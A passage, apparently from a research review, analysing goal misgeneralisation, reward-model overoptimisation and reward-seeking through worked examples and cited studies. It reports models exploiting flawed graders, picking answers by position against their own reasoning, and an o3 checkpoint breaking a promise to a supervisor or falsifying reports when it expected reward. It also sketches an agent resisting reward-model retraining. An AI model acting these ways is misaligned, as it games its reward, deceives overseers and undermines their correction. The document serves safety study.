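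The following example uses their set-up with chosen numbers. Each case has a correct label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The intended feature *x*₁ always equals *y*. The proxy *x*₂ is larger: it equals 3*y* in 95% of cases and −3*y* in the other 5%. The classifier computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts the sign of the result. Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the average of exp(−*y* × output), which is large when the output has the wrong sign. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent adds

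0.1 × (0.95*A* + 0.05*D*) to *w*₁

0.1 × 3 × (0.95*A* − 0.05*D*) to *w*₂

Here *A* = exp(−(*w*₁ + 3*w*₂)) is the loss when the proxy agrees with the label, and *D* = exp(−(*w*₁ − 3*w*₂)) is the loss when it disagrees. Both equal 1 at the start, so the first step gives *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The proxy gets the larger weight even though it is less reliable. When the two features disagree, the intended one contributes 0.1 towards the right answer and the proxy contributes 0.81 towards the wrong one.

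In the table below, a positive margin (*y* × output) means a correct prediction. The last column shows a new case where the proxy is wrong and has size 4, slightly larger than anything in training.

| Steps | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Margin, proxy right | Margin, proxy wrong | Margin, proxy wrong and larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.71 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.87 | −1.03 | −1.51 |
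| 100 | 1.70 | 0.49 | 3.17 | 0.23 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.49 | 5.27 | 2.33 | 1.84 |

After ten steps the classifier gets 95% of its training cases right, but it would get none right if the proxy were always wrong. After 100 steps it fits every training label, including those where the proxy is wrong. It still fails on the new case, and a developer who checked only the training labels would miss that failure.

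The proxy leads at first because it is larger. Size scales both the gradient and the output, so a proxy three times as large gains influence nine times as fast. If both features had a size of 1, the intended one would lead from the first step, by 0.1 to 0.09, and stay ahead.

More training helps, but slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues show that, with infinitesimal steps, the proxy's weight can't exceed ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/(2*B*), where *B* is the proxy's size and *p* is how often it is right. Here that is ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. The intended weight has to grow enough to exceed the proxy's influence, but the gradients shrink because most cases are already correct. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only about 2.3 to *w*₁. After 1,000 steps, a misleading proxy of size 8 would still produce a wrong prediction.

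Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To test it in neural networks, they started with a set of images in which an added proxy agreed with the label exactly half of the time. They then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new pictures or wrong labels, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the proxy. As in Wong and colleagues' screening experiment, changing how often certain correct examples appeared in training was enough to change what the model learned.

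The other cause they identify, a geometric skew, can persist however long training lasts. Under suitable conditions, long training leads a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin. In the image data they studied, fitting more examples required larger weights. Using shape alone for the whole dataset therefore requires larger weights than using the background for most images and shape to correct the minority where the background misleads. The resulting classifier fits every label but still depends on the background.

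Models also learn some proxies because they are easier to learn than the real goal, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. For example, an agent can learn to run right without learning to recognise a coin. A proxy can also provide more frequent feedback than the real goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

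### Evidence from language models

A language model can show the same pattern after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions like *j* + *o* − 6. Every sample had exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user for two values before it answered. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked "What's 6?" when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

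*Position-confounded* training is a more recent example and is closer to reward hacking. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) rewarded models from several families for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, in a training set where the correct answer was A. The models learned to choose by position. Sometimes their reasoning supported the right answer, but they still selected the letter rewarded in training. The habit carried over to data they had not trained on, and further training on unbiased questions reversed it unevenly.

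This split between reasoning and answer differs from the finding by Azarbal and colleagues that suspicious reasoning seemed to encourage cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning could think these models had learned the subject. The training set is artificial because developers can easily shuffle the options, but they can only shuffle features they have thought of.

The problem is less obvious in coding tasks. If every test in training is correct and the model can't tamper with them, "solve the problem" and "make the tests pass" earn identical rewards. They earn different rewards only when a test is wrong or the model can replace it. A model could therefore learn the wrong rule from accurate tests, but the runs in which Wong et al. and Khursheed et al. prevented tampering suggest that models usually don't.

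Clear cases in deployed models are hard to find because outsiders rarely know whether the labels were correct. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite being trained to be harmless. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the model had learned what the labels rewarded.

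### Labels that stop where people can check

Developers could fix CoinRun by moving the coin because they could see where it was. But sometimes people can't label the cases where two rules would give different answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

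The AI considers complicated sequences of actions and predicts what a camera will show after each one. People approve the sequences for which the predicted footage ends with the diamond on its pedestal. Some of those sequences might leave a fake diamond there or tamper with the camera. The AI's prediction would have to take the tampering into account, so in some sense the AI has the information people need. Developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the AI's internal computations. They train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer.

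At least two reporters would fit those labels. A direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. This problem arises even if every label is correct, but any mistake in the labels would favour the simulator, because it would copy the mistake.

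Better labels reduce a reporter's errors but may not eliminate them. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool other observers, and then label the result using knowledge those observers lacked. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of would still fit those labels. If AI assistants helped people understand more, a reporter could simulate a person with that help. Each improvement makes the remaining errors rarer and harder to notice, because they occur only where the AI understands something that even the better-informed labellers don't.

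One objection is that Christiano and colleagues assume the AI and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, while real models are much messier. They reply that a training method ought to work in simple cases too, and that messiness probably won't make honest reporting easier. This is a good reply given their aim, which is a method that works in the worst case, but it doesn't show that a real model would become a human simulator. Simulating a person's beliefs might take more computation than translating information the AI already has, and training might then favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way to answer.

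The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, considers a way to favor reporters that say what the AI knows over human simulators. A human simulator uses only what a person could observe, so its answers should vary less with the AI's internal state. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would vary a great deal without reporting what the AI knows.

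Experiments since then have tested parts of the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer hard questions untruthfully when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, but not when "Alice" does. Probes of the models' internal activations, trained only on easy questions from Alice's prompts, could to a significant extent recover the truth about hard questions in Bob's prompts. This is encouraging because labels on easy cases were enough to find information that the models' answers got wrong. The problem was still easier than the vault, because the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions and had built the untruthfulness into the models. The models hadn't learned it by imitating what people believe.

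*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator. A model that learned how answers should change as evaluation improves might continue the trend beyond the best evaluator available. But a model that takes "ideal" to mean the best evaluator it has seen would also fit the training labels, so the method still depends on which rule the model learns.

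### Error or reward hack?

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from failures caused by a badly specified reward. In those failures, the misbehaving model scores well on the reward, whereas their CoinRun agent scored badly on its training reward once the coin had moved. Under the broader definition used here, such a model may still be reward hacking if its behaviour would score well on some other flawed measure that people might plausibly use.

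| What the model learned | A flawed measure that would reward it | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| To recognise a hospital instead of pneumonia | None that anyone would plausibly use | No, this is an error |
| To run to the end of a level | Distance covered | Only if someone scores the game that way |
| To choose answer A | A test with the same bias | Yes, on such a test |
| To make visible tests pass | Share of tests passed | Yes |
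| To report what a person would believe | That person's approval | Yes |

The human simulator is the most worrying of these because people would check it using the same flawed measure. Its mistakes look correct to the people relying on it, whereas the hospital classifier's mistakes show up as soon as doctors compare its predictions with later diagnoses. A model might also learn to pursue the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

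None of this explains why cheating increased on the training distribution in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, where a rule of special-casing wrong tests would have contradicted the labels. The two failures also need different checks. Testing on held-out problems of the same kind was enough to detect the extra cheating in GPT-4o-mini, but a similar test would not detect that an agent had only learned to run to the right, because it would appear to have learned the game on every level with the coin at the end.

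## Why can a reward model trained on correct labels still be exploited?

A reward model trained on correct labels is usually accurate on responses similar to the labelled ones. But reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more the policy is optimised for high scores, the more of these errors it exploits.

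With a reward model, a policy can get worse during training while its measured reward goes up. In the coin game, by contrast, agents received accurate rewards throughout training and failed only when the levels changed.

### From labels to a policy

The labels usually compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. The reward model *r* gives each response a score, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

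P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one.

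A reward model's errors may average out over randomly chosen responses, but not over the highest-scoring ones, because a response is more likely to score highly if the reward model overrates it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the simplest case, where the score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of true reward on average. With noise like this, the true reward rises less than the score, but a higher score still means a better response on average. The true reward can fall as the score rises only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

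### Wrong about one response in a thousand

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99.9% of a policy's ordinary responses, whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The other 0.1% have a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 1. Its average error is only 0.001, and a random sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of including none of the misscored ones.

The table shows the results of best-of-*n* sampling. Its last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from ordinary ones.

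| Samples (*n*) | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average score of the winner | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.9 |

The score rises in every row, but the true reward peaks at about 30 samples and then falls to zero. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The reward model is the same throughout, and this can happen even if every label is correct, as long as no label covered the flawed responses.

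### How far away are the errors?

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a policy π from the original policy π₀ is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · ln( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ), summed over all responses *y*

The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the policies are identical. A policy that writes only the flawed responses, in their usual proportions, always scores 1 but earns no true reward. It makes each of those responses 1,000 times as likely as before, so every logarithm in the sum is ln 1000 and the divergence is 6.9 nats.

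A distance of 6.9 nats is small because it covers the whole response. Over 500 tokens, it averages about 0.014 nats per token. Making the reward model more accurate increases the distance slowly, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold reduction in the size of the flawed set. If only 0.01% of responses were flawed, reaching them would take 9.2 nats.

Developers often try to keep the policy close to the original by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the known formula for the policy that does best under this penalty:

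π\*(*y* | *x*) is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

In the example, a β of 0.1 works fairly well. The best policy writes flawed responses 2.4% of the time, and its average true reward is about 0.78. With a β of 0.02, the best policy writes flawed responses 87% of the time, and its average true reward drops to 0.11. The best β depends on how common the errors are and how highly they score, which the developer doesn't know.

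A hard limit on KL guarantees little unless it is very strict. With a limit of 1 nat, a policy could write flawed responses up to 22% of the time. To guarantee that flawed responses stay below 1%, the developer would have to set the limit at 0.014 nats, which would allow the average true reward to rise only from 0.45 to about 0.49. These are worst cases, since a policy in training also finds good responses that score well. But they show that a low average error and a modest KL limit together don't rule out serious exploitation.

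The worst case is worse if the reward has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of the true reward and an error. It proves that when the score is heavy-tailed under the original policy, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. If the error causes the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of these policies approaches a value no higher than the original policy's.

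Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces a response with such an error once in every 1,000 raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.01 nats. The quality of the other 999 responses is unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and barely raise the average score.

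This makes the extreme failure unlikely for reward models like those two, but it doesn't rule out the ordinary kind. The score in the 0.1% example never exceeds 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed, yet the true reward still falls to zero. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and in this example they all occur on worthless responses. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption probably fails in practice too.

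### Robots trained on noise-free preferences

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether reward models learn errors like this from correct labels. They used simulated robot tasks with known true reward functions. A robot arm had to reach a target in one task, feed a person with a spoon in another, and scratch an itch on a person's arm in a third.

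The researchers recorded a skilled policy acting with varying amounts of randomness, so the data ranged from expert to very poor performance. They then used the true reward function to label 52,326 pairs of recordings, with no noise in the labels. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a new policy, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the true reward | Success after training on the reward model |
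|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The reinforcement learning had worked, because in all three tasks the reward models scored the bad policies above the good ones. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the recordings, and spinning moved the arm far faster than it had moved in the data. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the face. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one in the mouth.

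These are proxy features like those in the coin game, but here the policy created the unfamiliar situations itself. Accuracy on the test pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Scratching improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. Even with correct labels, a reward model can't learn to use information it doesn't receive. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model in one version of the feeding task but still accounted for it in the labels, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping food on it and succeeded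 4.0% of the time.

More labels helped on some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% at feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% at scratching. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on speed, the reward model was roughly right once it had 7,140 comparisons. So the failure is not inevitable, though each result averages only three runs.

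In separate tests, Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, for example by reversing 10% of them at random. This generally made the policies worse. With two of the four kinds of noise, the reward models were at least as accurate on new comparisons as those trained on noise-free labels, but the policies trained with them performed far worse. So correct labels helped, even where a standard accuracy test would not have shown it.

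I know of no direct repeat of these robot experiments with current models.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied the same problem in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still whenever the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. Choosing the comparisons that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and fully ranking the recordings, raised the average return in most tasks. The researchers describe the statistical evidence, from five runs per task, as not particularly strong.

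### How much optimisation can a set of labels support?

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true reward in language models. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each pair of responses, the one the gold model scored higher was labelled as better, so the labels were perfectly correct by that model's standard. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised policies against them, and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

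The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-*n*: true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

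Larger reward models and more labels both raised the true reward and reduced its decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going over the same labels four times made no difference. A KL penalty, like early stopping, limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

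The problem also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response's reward is independent of the others. After *M* comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most *K* can improve the average true reward by no more than

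σ · √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with *M* comes from a simple count. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant response among those 2*M*, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average.

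This limit is the same whether the labels are noisy or correct, and it rises slowly as labels are added. If every response were relevant, 600 comparisons would allow an improvement of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow 5.2. Ten times as many labels allow about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, the same effect as making the flawed set ten times smaller in the earlier example.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward from best-of-*n* sampling grew roughly in proportion to √(ln *M*). For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a fit proportional to ln *M* and 57.1% for one proportional to *M*. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than for the exact formula. The pattern also held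 when noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The theoretical limit doesn't strictly apply to real reward models, which can learn something about one response from labels on another. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. In both this study and Gao's, a label is correct if it matches the gold model. Human labellers can also misjudge what they want, which would add errors that neither study measures.

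### Can new labels keep up with the policy?

Developers can respond to exploitation by labelling the policy's latest responses, retraining the reward model with those labels and then continuing to train the policy. In the 0.1% example, a policy that had started to favour flawed responses would produce many of them to label, so the retrained reward model would probably stop overrating them.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of relabelling by assuming that each round starts a fresh curve with the same α and β. Ten rounds could then achieve ten times the best improvement from one round. This estimate is too optimistic because the same kinds of improvement can't be available in every round.

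Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and noise-free labels from a larger gold model. Exploitation tended to decrease from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth in every set-up. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation.

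Tien and colleagues had less success with their robots. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time adding comparisons that involved ten new recordings. The reward model remained accurate on test comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly.

Relabelling also relies on seeing a bad response before it does serious harm. An agent that can plan might work out that an action it has never tried would get a high score from the reward model. If it could read the reward model's weights, it could search for high-scoring outcomes directly and then look for a way to bring them about. If the first attempt caused irreversible damage, a correct label afterwards would be too late. The agent might also predict that developers would retrain the reward model once they noticed the problem. Retraining would lead to outcomes that the current reward model scores lower, so the agent would have a reason to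 prevent it.

This argument assumes an agent that deliberately aims for high scores from its reward model, but a policy can exploit a reward model without having that aim. What the agent can affect also matters. If a chatbot in training writes a worthless answer, developers can read it and label it before anyone relies on it. If an agent has access to real systems, its actions may take effect before developers can review and label them.

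*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument about fixed rewards that judge only outcomes. A comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit of information about what people want, so 300,000 comparisons convey at most 37.5 kilobytes. The paper argues that ruling out every disastrous outcome would take far more information than developers could provide. It also gives conditions under which an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises such a reward will produce a catastrophe, while random behaviour would be safe.

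Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, so it could do little damage. A very capable one could find extreme ways to score well on outages and simulated tests. They show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, much as 30 samples did better than one or 10,000 in the earlier example. Their result assumes that the reward stays fixed and that most arbitrary goals are disastrous when pursued to the limit. Developers can relax the first assumption by relabelling, if they get the chance.

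### Making unfamiliar responses less attractive

Developers could instead discourage the policy from relying on scores that the reward model has little basis for, for example by detecting unfamiliar responses and penalising them. Detecting these responses should be easier than scoring them correctly, because the detector only has to recognise that they are unusual. But Tien and colleagues tried a similar approach, and it made the policies do even worse. They trained a classifier to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the recordings, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. The policies apparently learned to exploit the classifier too. The researchers did not update the classifier during training, so a detector that keeps learning might do better.

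Penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence may also help, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π₀ over the new policy's responses and subtracts 1, without taking a logarithm. For the policy that writes only flawed responses, it is 999, while the KL divergence is 6.9. If the flawed set were ten times smaller, the chi-squared divergence would be 9,999, while the KL divergence would rise only to 9.2. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy much more strongly from concentrating on very rare responses. *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action, and reports less reward hacking than with KL penalties in four realistic settings.

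Both kinds of penalty discourage all unusual responses, including unusually good ones. A better reward model would account for its own uncertainty. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal reward model scores each response at its expected true reward, given all the labels. An unfamiliar response then gets an average score instead of a high one. No policy that relies on the same labels can exploit this reward model on average, because the policy's expected score equals its expected true reward. Training a neural network on comparisons doesn't guarantee scores like these, as the spinning robot arm showed.

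A more cautious option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose five reward models each overrate 0.1% of responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only one response in 10¹⁵, and a policy would have to move 34.5 nats to reach those responses. If all five overrate the same responses, it would have to move only 6.9 nats. Reward models trained on the same labels will probably share some of their errors, because they lack information about the same cases.

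Developers can also train a single reward model to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one, but a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This suggests that a reward model can be pessimistic enough to make a separate limit on the policy unnecessary, at least in those tests. But a pessimistic reward model may also underrate a good solution that looks unlike anything people have labelled.

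## Does training on accurate rewards teach a model to seek reward?

The exploits in the previous section all relied on errors in the scores. But even accurate scores don't show why a model earns them. The model might be trying to do the task, or it might be choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded, even against the developers' wishes. Researchers use the term reward-seeking for the second case.

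Studies from 2026 found that reward-seeking, or similar behaviour, increased during reinforcement learning. None trained a model on rewards known to be accurate and then measured its reward-seeking, so it is still unclear whether accurate rewards can cause it.

### The argument

Suppose every test in the vowel task is correct. One model reads the request and writes a function that counts vowels. Another writes the same function because it works out that the grader, the process that scores its work, will check the count. The argument's first premise is that these two models earn the same reward, so training can't favour either. The second is that training sometimes produces a model like the one that thinks about the grader. The third is that such a model will exploit a weak grader when it encounters one, for example by returning 3 for "queue" to pass the wrong test.

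The first premise is nearly true by definition. More varied data helped in the coin game, but it can't help here, because if a model could earn the reward without doing the task, or do the task without earning the reward, the reward would be inaccurate. Training on accurate rewards can penalise a reward-seeking model only when it guesses wrongly about what the grader will reward.

The third premise is also plausible, provided the model can recognise and exploit a weak grader. Most of the uncertainty is about the second premise.

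### Why would a model aim at the reward?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking because working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, succeeds under almost any reward. A model can use the same strategy for maths, code and essays. But if every reward is accurate, doing what the user asked is an equally general strategy, and it doesn't require guessing what the grader will reward.

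Suppose an honest model earns a reward of 1 on every task except a share *f*, where the grader rewards something other than doing the task and the model earns 0. A reward-seeker earns 1 on every task except a share *e*, where it misjudges the grader and earns 0. Their average rewards are 1 − *f* and 1 − *e*, so reward-seeking earns more only if *e* is smaller than *f*. With accurate rewards, *f* is zero and reward-seeking can at best tie. If the grader is flawed on 2% of tasks, a reward-seeker that misjudges it on 1% of tasks earns more than the honest model.

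Accurate rewards could still encourage reward-seeking if reasoning about the grader helps a model do the task. The vowel task doesn't specify whether "y" counts as a vowel, or what to return for an empty string. A model that reasons about what the tests probably check may handle these cases better than one that doesn't. Training would then reinforce that reasoning along with the better code. Reasoning about what the user probably wants could help just as much, so the effect depends on which the model tends to consider first. The many descriptions of grading in its training text, and prompts that mention tests, might lead it to consider the grader first.

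Training reinforces thoughts about the grader only if they also improve the answers. In GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so training doesn't on average reinforce a thought that occurs equally often in good and bad responses. Accurate rewards could therefore teach a model to think about graders, but won't necessarily do so. A model that thinks about graders also might not obey them when they conflict with the user.

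### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A reward-seeker and an honest model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as though the belief were true. They did this rather than state the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

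In one version, a copy of the model learns from the documents that OpenAI's automated code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer for-loops. Another copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share using comprehensions when users prefer them)

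The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both.

The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials without one, models inferred that other people shared whatever preference the documents described. A model might then write comprehensions on the assumption that users wanted them too. The documents also never showed AI models following the grader, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

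To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trained to please. On three other coding evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new training did shift it towards users. That explanation seems reasonable, but it means changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

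### How the gap changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

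The preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities increased during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents. The increase in preference for the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but on two of the other main evaluations it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

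The researchers then tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affected its honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with an odds ratio in the last column calculated from the published rates.

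| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned from any documents, so the documents about a dishonest grader did not make an honest model lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect. The model then kept its promise most of the time, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In both evaluations, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded for.

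These beliefs may not take hold deeply. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents failed to stop a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more generally, even though behavioural tests suggested the model had accepted the intended belief. Documents did steer what a model learned from later training when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. A grader's preference for one style of quotation mark is probably new to a model, whereas the model may already have views about whether graders reward honesty. The coding-style results are therefore somewhat less open to this criticism than the honesty results. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour directly, without any later training, and shallow beliefs would more easily explain the absence of a gap than a gap of 78 points.

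All of the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run. That evidence also doesn't show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because the method counts both as reward-seeking.

### Reasoning about graders during training

An earlier study of the same training run, Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI alignment blog, 2026), examined the model's written reasoning. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. For example, a model playing a quality inspector is metagaming if it considers how someone will score its inspection report.

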